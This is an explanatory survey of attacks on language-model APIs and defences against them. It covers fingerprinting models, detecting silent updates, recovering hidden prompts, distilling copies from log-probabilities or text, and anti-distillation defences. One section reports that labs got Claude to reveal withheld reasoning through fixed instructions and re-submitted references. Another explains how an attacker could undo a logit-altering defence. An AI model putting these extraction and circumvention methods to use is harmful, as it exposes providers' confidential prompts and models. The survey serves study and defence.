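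A new hidden prompt changes the hidden vectors but not the projection layer, so the logits change while the image stays the same. Full fine-tuning also changes the projection layer, and therefore the image. LoRA, which takes fewer resources than full fine-tuning, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. If it changes the projection layer, it would leave a recognisable trace in the image, but the researchers had no efficient way to find that trace and left it to future work. If it doesn't, the image stays the same and the update looks like a new hidden prompt.

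In practice it is hard even to establish that the logits are the same, because they fluctuate between identical requests. To account for this, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the top-k log-probabilities. They average each token's log-probability within each of two periods and compare the averages. To see whether the difference could be chance, they shuffle the replies between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

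In tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the removal of one weight in 1,024, although LoRA updates were harder to detect. Hourly checks of one model would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only text.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The changes are unconfirmed because nobody outside the providers knows what happened, but the researchers counted only those at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

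This method needs top-k log-probabilities but no logit bias, so it works on many more APIs than fingerprinting with the image does. But it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. A provider can also make it more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on the reselling service OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

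### Whether someone could forge the fingerprint

An image is poor evidence in a dispute, because anyone who has collected enough outputs to find it can mix them in new proportions and get a vector that lies in the image but that the model never produced. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, propose a stricter test. Nearly all current models normalise the hidden vector to a fixed length, so each model's hidden vectors lie on a sphere. The projection layer stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in many dimensions. The model's real outputs lie on the surface of the ellipsoid, but an arbitrary mixture of them will almost certainly miss it.

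They compared four open models after adjusting each model's outputs to fit the images of the others, in effect forging the older fingerprint. The ellipsoid still identified the right model every time, by a margin of several orders of magnitude.

All known methods of forging this signature require an attacker to work out the ellipsoid. Five points determine an ellipse on a flat page, and about h²/2 outputs determine the ellipsoid for a model of width h. At the upper limit of 4,650 for gpt-3.5-turbo, an attacker would need 10.8 million outputs, which Finlayson and colleagues estimate would cost $150,699, compared with $1,056 for babbage-002. Computing the ellipsoid is harder still, because the time grows with the sixth power of the width. They estimate that it would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, but they extrapolated this from tests with widths of at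 most 256 and warn against taking it literally. They also can't rule out a shortcut.

They imagine a law that makes providers give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a customer sued over a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the log-probabilities. A dishonest customer could still save real vectors from different replies and combine them into a text the model never produced. The scheme also requires full output vectors, but most customers receive only text.

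In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) use only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, as a fingerprint. The projection layer makes most orders impossible. In their small example, with seven tokens and a width of three, 352 of the 5,040 orders can occur. After they trained Pythia 70M for one more step, which changed each weight by at most about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of the full rankings they had taken from the original.

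They prove that constructing a projection layer to match a given set of rankings is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, so typical cases might be easier. It also leaves open whether someone could fake a single ranking without constructing a whole layer.

The same work shows that returning only a ranking of tokens, without the numbers, does not fully protect the projection layer. Given enough full rankings, Finlayson and colleagues could determine the width of Pythia 70M and recover an approximate, distorted copy of its last layer. They therefore suggest that APIs return only the top of the ranking. For this model, a list of between about 370 and 16,000 tokens would identify it without revealing the layer, and they propose the model's width as a cautious limit. Providers now return far fewer tokens than even the lower figure. The APIs that Chauvin and colleagues surveyed gave between 5 and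 20 log-probabilities.

### Recovering hidden prompts

Full output vectors also contain information about the preceding text. Many companies build products by putting a hidden prompt before the customer's message, and may regard that prompt as confidential. Morris and colleagues showed that a single vector is often enough to reconstruct much of the prompt.

They first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the model's predictions much later in the text. The probabilities of likely tokens could be almost unchanged, but those of unlikely tokens still differed. They then trained a second model, with 222 million parameters, to recover a prompt from the next-token probabilities. They trained it on about 2.3 million prompts, each paired with the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave for the next token.

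The second model exactly reproduced 27% of the prompts it had not seen. The figure was 23% for the chat version of Llama 2, while a similar model trained on the chat version's text replies reproduced none. Results were worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, such as coding requests to the chat version, where the figure was 8%. The attack needs nearly the whole vector, and reconstructions were poor when the researchers kept only the values for the most likely tokens. Five log-probabilities are therefore not enough unless the caller can recover the rest with logit bias.

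Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the image to improve the attack. About h log-probabilities contain all the information in a full vector, so they could collect vectors at many positions in the reply instead of one. For gpt-3.5-turbo, 21 positions would cost less than the single full vector that Morris and colleagues needed. Later positions help because replies tend to echo the prompt. In one example, the attack could recover "afraid" from the prompt once the model wrote "fear".

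With Llama 2 Chat as the target, exact recovery rose from 23% to 51% on familiar kinds of prompt. On coding requests it reached 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, which used only text. Because that method sometimes worked without log-probabilities, withholding them would make recovery harder but would not prevent it.

These figures are for ordinary requests. System messages, the hidden instructions a company would most want to protect, were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues scored the overlap between the guessed and true tokens from 0 to 100. The score was 89 for familiar requests but 38 and 34 for two collections of system messages. Extra training on 50 examples from each collection raised those two scores to 51 and 44.

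The attacker also has to train on the target's own outputs, because a model trained on outputs from Llama 2 7B did much worse on those from other models. For a closed model with a width of 4,600, collecting 16 positions for each of two million prompts would take about 37 billion calls at four log-probabilities per call. At $5 per million calls, that would cost $184,000, and longer prompts would cost more.

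### The case for leaving the access open

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* argues that the benefits of this access outweigh the harm to providers. Customers could detect unannounced changes, and auditors could check which model a company is running without seeing its weights. The authors think the harm is small because knowing the width does not help a competitor build a better model. They accept that full outputs help people copy a model or recover its hidden prompts, but point out that both were already possible and say that making them cheaper is unlikely to do much damage.

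The later results on hidden prompts weaken that last claim. Nazir and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the 2024 paper, more than doubled the exact recovery rate by making vectors cheaper to collect. They warn companies not to rely on the cost of an attack to protect sensitive prompts.

A provider can allow some of these uses and block others, because they need different access. Detecting updates requires only a few log-probabilities per reply. Collecting the image or recovering prompts by this method also requires logit bias, or some other way to measure thousands of chosen tokens. If an API returned the top five log-probabilities but didn't offer logit bias, customers could still notice a change, but they could no longer use the image to tell what kind it was.

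According to the 2024 paper, OpenAI apparently responded by making full outputs very expensive, but not impossible, to collect. The paper argues that this protects less than it seems to, because someone who already has the model's image can recover each new output with a binary search on about 4,096 tokens. That takes some 110,000 calls instead of 2.7 million. The image would stay valid until OpenAI changed the projection layer.

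In the summer of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several other providers to confirm suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

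## Training a copy from a model's output probabilities

Most of the attacks so far recover facts about a model, while distillation tries to produce a working copy. An attacker trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the target, the teacher, without needing to know the teacher's inner layers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and most of the experiments below come from that work. Those companies can see every logit, but an attacker sees only what the API returns.

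### What the student learns from each token

At each position in a training text, the teacher and the student both compute a probability for every token. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is

KL = sum over all tokens of t × log(t / s)

where t is the teacher's probability for a token and s is the student's. In the three-token example, the teacher gives "mat" 66.5%, "sofa" 24.5% and "roof" 9.0%. If the student starts with 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is 0.068. Training then pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to t − s, so the push is +0.165 for "mat", −0.055 for "sofa" and −0.110 for "roof".

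An attacker who sees only text doesn't know t. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the target is then 100% for the token the teacher produced and 0% for all others, which is ordinary training on text. If that token is "mat", the pushes are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. One time in eleven it is "roof", which gets a push of +0.8, in the wrong direction. Over many draws, the pushes average out to the ones that the full probabilities give at once, but the individual pushes are very noisy.

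To estimate a probability of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.02, the attacker needs 400 samples, because √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02. A single returned log-probability of −1.609 gives the exact value. But the student learns from thousands of similar positions at once, and the noise at one partly cancels the noise at another, so a log-probability isn't worth 400 tokens of text in training. Only experiments can show how much the probabilities help the student.

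### What a short list leaves out

The APIs that Chauvin and colleagues surveyed returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per position, so an attacker has to decide how to handle the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the API lists only "mat" and "sofa". The attacker could treat the list as complete and scale the two probabilities up to 73.1% and 26.9%, but the student would then learn that "roof" is impossible. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) prove that the same thing happens if the attacker leaves the listed probabilities unscaled and ignores the rest.

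Alternatively, the attacker could scale the student's probabilities for the listed tokens in the same way as the teacher's. Then only the ratio between "mat" and "sofa" affects the score. A student that gives them 36.6% and 13.4%, and gives "roof" the other 50%, gets a perfect score because the ratio is right. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that this training does not push the total probability outside the list up or down. In their test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama student trained on the 256 most likely tokens of Llama 3.1 8B put 7.8% of its probability outside the list, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on the whole distribution and 2.2% for the teacher. When they also trained the student on the actual next token in the text, its share outside the list fell to 5.4%.

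One better way to handle the missing probability is to add a token that stands for everything outside the list, so that the student also has to match the total probability of those tokens. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this correction. Another is to give the missing probability to the token that comes next in the training text.

Anshumann and colleagues compared these methods by training 300-million-parameter students on web text with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The loss in the table is the average negative log-probability the student gives to the actual next token. A fall of 0.06 means the student gives that token about 6% more probability.

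| Log-probabilities per position | Loss, list treated as complete | Loss, remainder given to the next token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.78 |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| All | 2.75 | – |

An attacker who treated five log-probabilities as the full distribution would get a worse student than one who ignored the teacher. With the correction, five log-probabilities gave 44% of the full distribution's improvement, and 20 gave 73%. The imaginary token method gave 59% with 50 log-probabilities. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit from the number of log-probabilities that APIs offer.

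These students learned from existing web text, using the teacher's probabilities at every position. To get those probabilities through an API, an attacker needs either an API that scores supplied text and returns a top-k list at each position, or a separate query for each position. An attacker who trains on the teacher's own replies gets the lists along with the text.

Anshumann and colleagues replace the top-k list with tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution at each position, and use the counts as the target. With an average of 12 different tokens per position, the student matched the loss of one trained on the full distribution. An attacker could collect such counts without log-probabilities by repeatedly asking a completions API for the next token after the same text. But doing this for the 10 billion tokens of text that Anshumann and colleagues trained on would take at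 least 120 billion draws.

An attacker who can set logit bias and has already collected the model's image could instead rebuild the full distribution at each position. For a width of 4,096, this would take about 800 calls per position and cost 0.4 cents, or $40,000 for a modest training set of 10 million tokens. Few attackers would have reason to pay for the full distribution, since a corrected list of 20 already gives most of the benefit.

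### Teachers and students with different tokenizers

A log-probability belongs to a particular token, and different model families split text into tokens differently. Suppose the student has a single token for "sofa", while the teacher produces "so" and then "fa". If the teacher assigns 30% to "so" and then 80% to "fa", the student's target for "sofa" should be their product, 24%. The 30% alone would be the wrong target because it also covers words like "soap" and "socks".

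The attacker can do this sum for words in the teacher's reply, since the API returns a log-probability for each piece. The alternatives that the teacher did not choose are what log-probabilities add to the text, but the API returns at most the first piece of each one. If the reply was "mat", the attacker may see 30% for "so" but cannot tell how much of that belongs to "sofa".

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods for distilling across tokenizers. Some use optimal transport, which looks for the way to turn one set of probabilities into another with the least total movement of probability, so the two vocabularies don't have to match. Others align the two models' internal representations, which an API doesn't return. An attacker could also avoid the mismatch by building a student with the teacher's tokenizer,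 if the provider has published it. The attacker then couldn't start from most existing open models without retraining the parts that depend on the vocabulary.

### Scoring text that the student wrote

A student that learns only from good text may do badly when it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake, it is soon in a situation that never came up in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it generates itself, using the teacher's probabilities as the training signal.

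In the simplest version, the trainer compares the log-probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each token the student generated. Suppose the student continued "The cat is on the" with "roof", giving that token a log-probability of −1.609 (20%), while the teacher gives it −2.408 (9%). The student's value is 0.799 higher than the teacher's, so training makes the student less likely to generate "roof" there. The trainer does the same for each later token the student generated. Fuller versions compare several possible tokens at each position, or the whole vocabulary.

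When the student writes the training text, the attacker needs scoring access, meaning an API that returns the teacher's log-probabilities for text the attacker supplies. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that many closed models' APIs do not expose the logits needed for this. The attacker can instead use top-k log-probabilities with logit bias, which takes at least one query per token. The number of queries grows quickly because the student changes during training, so the attacker has to keep scoring new text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a fairly small run with 625 steps of 32 texts each, or 20,000 texts. With scoring access, this would take 20,000 queries. With top-k log-probabilities and logit bias, it would take at least two million if each text had 100 tokens.

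On-policy training also seems to make short lists more harmful. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a small Qwen student on its own text, using either the teacher's top 100 tokens or its full distribution. Where the teacher was fairly sure of the next token, the student's divergence from it was 0.45 with the list and 0.42 with the full distribution. Where the teacher was unsure, the figures were 4.03 and 0.59. They rescaled both models' probabilities and did not train on any reference text, so nothing controlled the probability outside the list. One of the corrections above might have helped.

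*Typhoon-S* (2026) reports a much smaller difference on practical tests. An on-policy student scored 43.9 on average with full logits and 42.8 with top-k. The full logits helped most when the student had to mix Thai with another language, and made little difference in mathematics.

### How much the probabilities add

Anshumann and colleagues also trained students with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with Llama 3 8B as the teacher. All the students in the table trained on the same text, and the top-k students used their lists without correction.

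| Training signal | Loss | Standard tests | Tests after instruction training | Answers graded by a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.37 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 60.2 |
| Text and top 12 | 2.50 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Text and top 50 | 2.40 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| Text and full distribution | 2.34 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 62.2 |

Training on the full distribution added about two points on standard tests, and four after the students had learned to follow instructions. Training on only the top 12 tokens gave about half of the first gain and most of the second, even though that student had the worst loss. It was overconfident, which raises the loss but often leaves the top-ranked answer unchanged. However, it came last when a larger model graded the students' written answers.

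An attacker might gain less than this. In a test with a smaller student, using Llama 3 8B as the teacher lowered the student's loss only from 2.99 to 2.98. The loss fell to 2.96 when the researchers first fine-tuned the teacher on 50 billion tokens of text like the student's training data, which a customer of a closed model could hardly do.

Studies of truncation alone have produced different results on how much it matters. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, distilled Llama 3.1 8B into a model of about 3.2 billion parameters and found almost the same training loss with the top 100 tokens as with the full distribution, but they didn't test the finished students on new text. Khanbayov and Kurban ran that test and found a perplexity of 12.15 with the top 256 tokens, compared with 11.66 with the full distribution. For two pairs of Qwen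 models, however, the top 1,024 tokens gave slightly better results than the full distribution. The choice of models made more difference than the number of tokens kept.

In all of these experiments the text came from somewhere other than the teacher. An attacker who loses access to log-probabilities can still collect the teacher's replies, so it is fairer to compare students trained on those replies with and without the teacher's logits. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5 7B write short explanations for multiple-choice questions, kept 15,000 that led to the right answer and trained smaller Qwen models on them. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 52.6% when trained on the text alone and between 54.0% and 55.3% when it also learned from the logits, depending on the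 distillation method. The 3-billion-parameter student gained between 0.6 and 1.4 points from the logits. The 0.5-billion-parameter student gained at most 1.5 points, and one method lowered its score by nearly four points.

*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compares training on a teacher's text with training on its logits as ways to transfer a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the researchers planted in the teacher. Students trained only on the text acquired 77% of the effect that logits produced in one experiment with Qwen models, and 49% in one with Llama models. These percentages are for one planted behaviour and may not apply to general ability.

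*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its student, Qwen3 4B, initially averaged 15.6% on four mathematics competitions, while the 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 56.5%. Training on the teacher's written answers raised the student to 17.3%, and on-policy distillation with logits raised it to 32.8%. However, the second student learned from its own text as well as from logits. A third student, which also learned from its own text but received only written feedback from the teacher, reached 45.9%, so most of the 15-point gap between the first two may come from the on-policy training and not from the logits. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) also distils on-policy from text alone.

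Hong and colleagues also found that the teacher's log-probabilities were worse than chance at separating right solutions from wrong ones, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The teacher often gave higher probabilities to fluent but mistaken reasoning than to correct solutions in an unfamiliar style. A student that matches these probabilities therefore becomes more like the teacher, but not always better at the task.

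### A matrix that makes the logits less useful

A provider could return logits that are still useful to customers but are poor training data for a student model. Fang and colleagues built such a defence, which they describe as the first for language models against distillation from logits. (Some other defences, such as *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025), aim to make the text itself misleading.) Their method multiplies the logits by a fixed matrix before they are turned into probabilities. This adds a correction to the original logits, using the product of two thin matrices of rank 32. The method adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters.

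To find the correction, the researchers simulate an attack. They calculate how one training step would change the weights of a practice student model, first with the original logits and then with the altered ones. They adjust the matrix to make those two changes point in different directions while keeping the correct next token likely. By the end, the angle between the changes was about 101 degrees, so training on the altered logits moved the practice student's weights slightly against the direction of the original update.

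They then tested the matrix on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with students from the same families so that the tokenizers matched. The four distillation methods differ in how they measure the gap between teacher and student. One uses the KL divergence above. MiniLLM swaps the two models in the formula, which makes the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely tokens. AlphaNet and ABKD use adjustable formulas that include both of these divergences as special cases or lie between them. For all four methods, half of the training signal came from written answers and half from the logits.

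The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the Llama students, first without the matrix and then with it. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training signal | 3B, GSM8K | 1B, GSM8K | 3B, MMLU | 1B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers only | 46.9 | 25.4 | 40.1 | 31.3 |
| KL divergence | 46.3 → 42.9 | 24.0 → 20.1 | 41.3 → 38.9 | 33.0 → 29.0 |
| MiniLLM | 48.1 → 41.1 | 25.6 → 22.3 | 38.7 → 36.1 | 32.0 → 30.6 |
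| AlphaNet | 46.3 → 41.5 | 25.8 → 23.6 | 41.5 → 39.5 | 32.1 → 30.2 |
| ABKD | 45.3 → 40.0 | 23.9 → 19.9 | 42.7 → 39.6 | 33.7 → 30.8 |

The matrix lowered every score by 1.4 to 7.1 points. But on GSM8K it had little advantage to remove, because unaltered logits beat written answers alone in only three of eight results, by at most 1.3 points. Unaltered logits helped more consistently on MMLU, where seven of eight results were better, by up to 2.6 points.

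Fang and colleagues did not use the Llama models on their third dataset, a harder set of mathematics problems called MATH, because those models did poorly on it. The Qwen students gained 1.4 to 5.0 points on MATH from unaltered logits. With the matrix, they all did worse than students trained only on written answers.

The matrix also makes replies less accurate for ordinary users, because the model generates them from the altered logits. On MATH, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 53.8% to 50.4%, or 17 more wrong answers out of 500. This drop is as large as most of the gains that students lose because of the matrix, though Fang and colleagues call it marginal. They did not measure whether the altered probabilities still work as confidence estimates, which is one of the main reasons customers ask for them. Since the matrix is trained to make the correct token more likely, it could well make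 the model overconfident.

### Whether an attacker could get round the matrix

An attacker's simplest response is to stop using the logits. All sixteen Llama scores with the matrix are lower than those for written answers alone, so an attacker who tried both would drop the logits and lose only the benefit the logits had added. The damage is also easy to notice. In a problem about the price of pastries, one Qwen student worked out the cost of each item correctly but added them up to 794 instead of 694, then kept repeating 794.

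Sometimes the attacker wouldn't need to discard the altered logits. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored between 70.2% and 71.7% with them, compared with 68.4% from written answers alone. The matrix works best against students like the one in the simulation. On GSM8K, it lowered the practice students' scores by an average of 8.8 points and the other students' by 4.5, so an attacker might do better with a student unlike the practice ones.

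A more ambitious attacker could try to undo the matrix. Almost any matrix of the kind Fang and colleagues use has an inverse, and multiplying by the inverse restores the original logits, apart from rounding. An invertible matrix therefore preserves the logits' information about the prompt. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by a matrix cannot add any, but they wrongly take this as a guarantee that it removes some.

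An attacker who saved outputs from before the provider introduced the matrix could work out its effect by sending the same prompts again and comparing the new outputs with the old. Because the model's outputs are mixtures of a limited number of vectors, 4,096 independent pairs would be enough for Llama 3.1 8B. Without old outputs, the attacker could attach an adjustable matrix of the same form to the student, train the combination to match the API's outputs and then remove the matrix. This would work only if the written answers kept the student's own logits accurate, which is far from certain. Fang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence, so their results show only how well it works against one who doesn't.

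Undoing the matrix would require full output vectors, because the inverse mixes the logits of the whole vocabulary. These distillation tests also used full vectors, which Carlini and colleagues had not found in any production API. The matrix would be much harder to undo if a provider returned only a few altered log-probabilities, but Fang and colleagues did not measure how much protection the matrix gives in that case.

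## Copying a model that returns only text

The largest reported distillation campaigns appear to have used only text, so withholding log-probabilities would probably not have stopped them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Its account describes prompts and written replies and does not mention log-probabilities.

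### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic published these figures on 23 February 2026:

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

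Two of the techniques that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek use text as a substitute for log-probabilities. One was to show Claude a finished answer and ask it to write out the step-by-step reasoning that might have led to it. That text gives a student model many intermediate steps to learn from instead of a single result. The other was to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. The trainer can then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the student writes its own answers and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. Grading needs only an ordinary text reply, not scoring access, but each grade covers a whole answer, so it gives the student much less information than log-probabilities would.

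Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. It says the companies accessed Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run by proxy services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with unrelated requests from other customers.

Anthropic says it noticed the campaigns because accounts sent huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Anthropic linked the accounts to companies using IP addresses and data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

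These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic's post does not include the records behind the attributions, so outsiders can't check them, and it gives no response from the three companies. Anthropic also has a stake, because it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

Other US companies have made similar accusations. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported on a memo OpenAI sent to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026. In it, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions by using third-party services to hide where their requests came from. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Google also accused Chinese companies that month of harvesting its intellectual property.

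### Larger campaigns and hidden reasoning

In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a campaign it attributed to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. The letter described 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges and Moonshot's at over 23 million. The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't be added. The later one alone is about nine times the February total for all three companies.

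By then, attackers were trying to get text that Anthropic was withholding. Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, but the API returns a coded reference instead of the raw reasoning. The caller can send this reference back later so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Alibaba got Claude to write its reasoning in the visible reply by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

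Anthropic had withheld some information but left a feature that let callers recover it, as OpenAI had with logit bias.

Banning accounts did not end the campaigns either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Some labs also bought saved conversations from resellers. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the replies.

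Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment at the time. They quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

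Evidence of text-only distillation also comes from sources other than accusers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

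It is much less clear how much the copied text has helped. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of Qwen models. It also says, without giving figures, that in its own experiments a student model gained significantly from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the text helped, because some of it may not have improved the model at all.

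### Defences that change the text

A provider that withholds log-probabilities can also make the text it returns less useful for training. Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of this defence in *DistillGuard*. The teacher was Qwen3 14B and the student was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which could already follow instructions. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests), and a program altered the answers before the student trained on them.

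Three of the defences had another model paraphrase each answer, with increasing freedom to restructure it. Another three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with deliberately wrong ones. The others returned only the final answer without the reasoning, or cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

Jiang defined "distillation effectiveness" as the student's score with the defence divided by its score without it, so a value of 1 means the defence had no effect. To measure how much each defence harmed users, Jiang scored the teacher's own answers on the same tests and calculated what share of the teacher's score the defence removed. The tests were 500 mathematics problems, 164 programming problems and 80 conversations, which another model graded from 1 to 10.

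| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation | Average loss for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
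| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

The only large effect came from removing the reasoning, which reduced distillation effectiveness in mathematics to 0.46. The other 26 values lay between 0.93 and 1.03. Many of these differences could be chance, since a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two percentage points. The wrong answers steadily lowered the conversation scores, but they harmed users more. With 30% wrong answers, the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while the student's fell by 1.2 points. Paraphrasing also damaged the code that users received, lowering the teacher's programming score from 98.8% to between 87% and 90%.

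The experiment is weaker evidence against these defences than it looks, because Jiang does not report the student's scores before training. If the student could already solve 65% of the mathematics problems, a defence that wiped out everything it learned from the teacher would still have an effectiveness of 0.96. The student did almost as well in mathematics when 30% of its training answers were wrong, which is what one would expect if it was relying mainly on what it already knew. A better measure would compare how much the student gained with and without the defence.

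The finding for removing the reasoning is also odd. According to Jiang, the teacher writes its full response before the program deletes everything except the final answer, so accuracy should not change. Yet the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The program may have deleted or garbled many correct answers, or the test may have failed to recognise them. If the program damaged the answers, the student did badly partly because it trained on broken ones, and the experiment exaggerates both how much hiding reasoning hinders copying and how much it lowers the teacher's score.

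Jiang's attacker also used a simple method, sending each prompt once and training on every response. A more careful attacker could check mathematics answers with a solver, run the code and discard the failures. On the other hand, the teacher and student were both Qwen models, which may have made copying easier than between unrelated models.

### Training the teacher to mislead

The DOGe defence changes the teacher itself. Li and colleagues fine-tune only its last layer, aiming to keep its answers correct while pushing its token probabilities away from those of a small "proxy" model that stands in for the attacker's student. They apply the second aim only to the reasoning tokens, so that the final answer stays the same. In a typical result, the teacher still reasons coherently but adds expressions of doubt and unnecessary checks. Because these changes are in the text, they affect even an attacker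 who never sees a probability.

The training takes 100 steps. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher and school mathematics problems as the training data, the teacher's scores on four tests of mathematics and common sense changed by between −2.4 and +1.5 points. Its students lost far more, between 9.0 and 20.8 points for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and between 20.4 and 39.0 for a Gemma model of similar size. Neither student belonged to the same family as the proxy, so the defence does not depend on guessing exactly which model the attacker will use.

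The size of these losses is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues describe the baseline as students distilled from the unaltered teacher in one place and as the original students before any distillation in another. If the second description is right, the altered text made the students worse than they were before distillation. An attacker who tested the student would notice this and stop using the text.

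The defence is also hard to tune. The setting λ controls how strongly training favours misleading the student over keeping the teacher accurate. A value of 0.00001 gave modest protection, 0.00003 gave the results above, and 0.0001 reduced the scores of both teacher and student almost to zero. A provider would have to search for a safe value for each new model.

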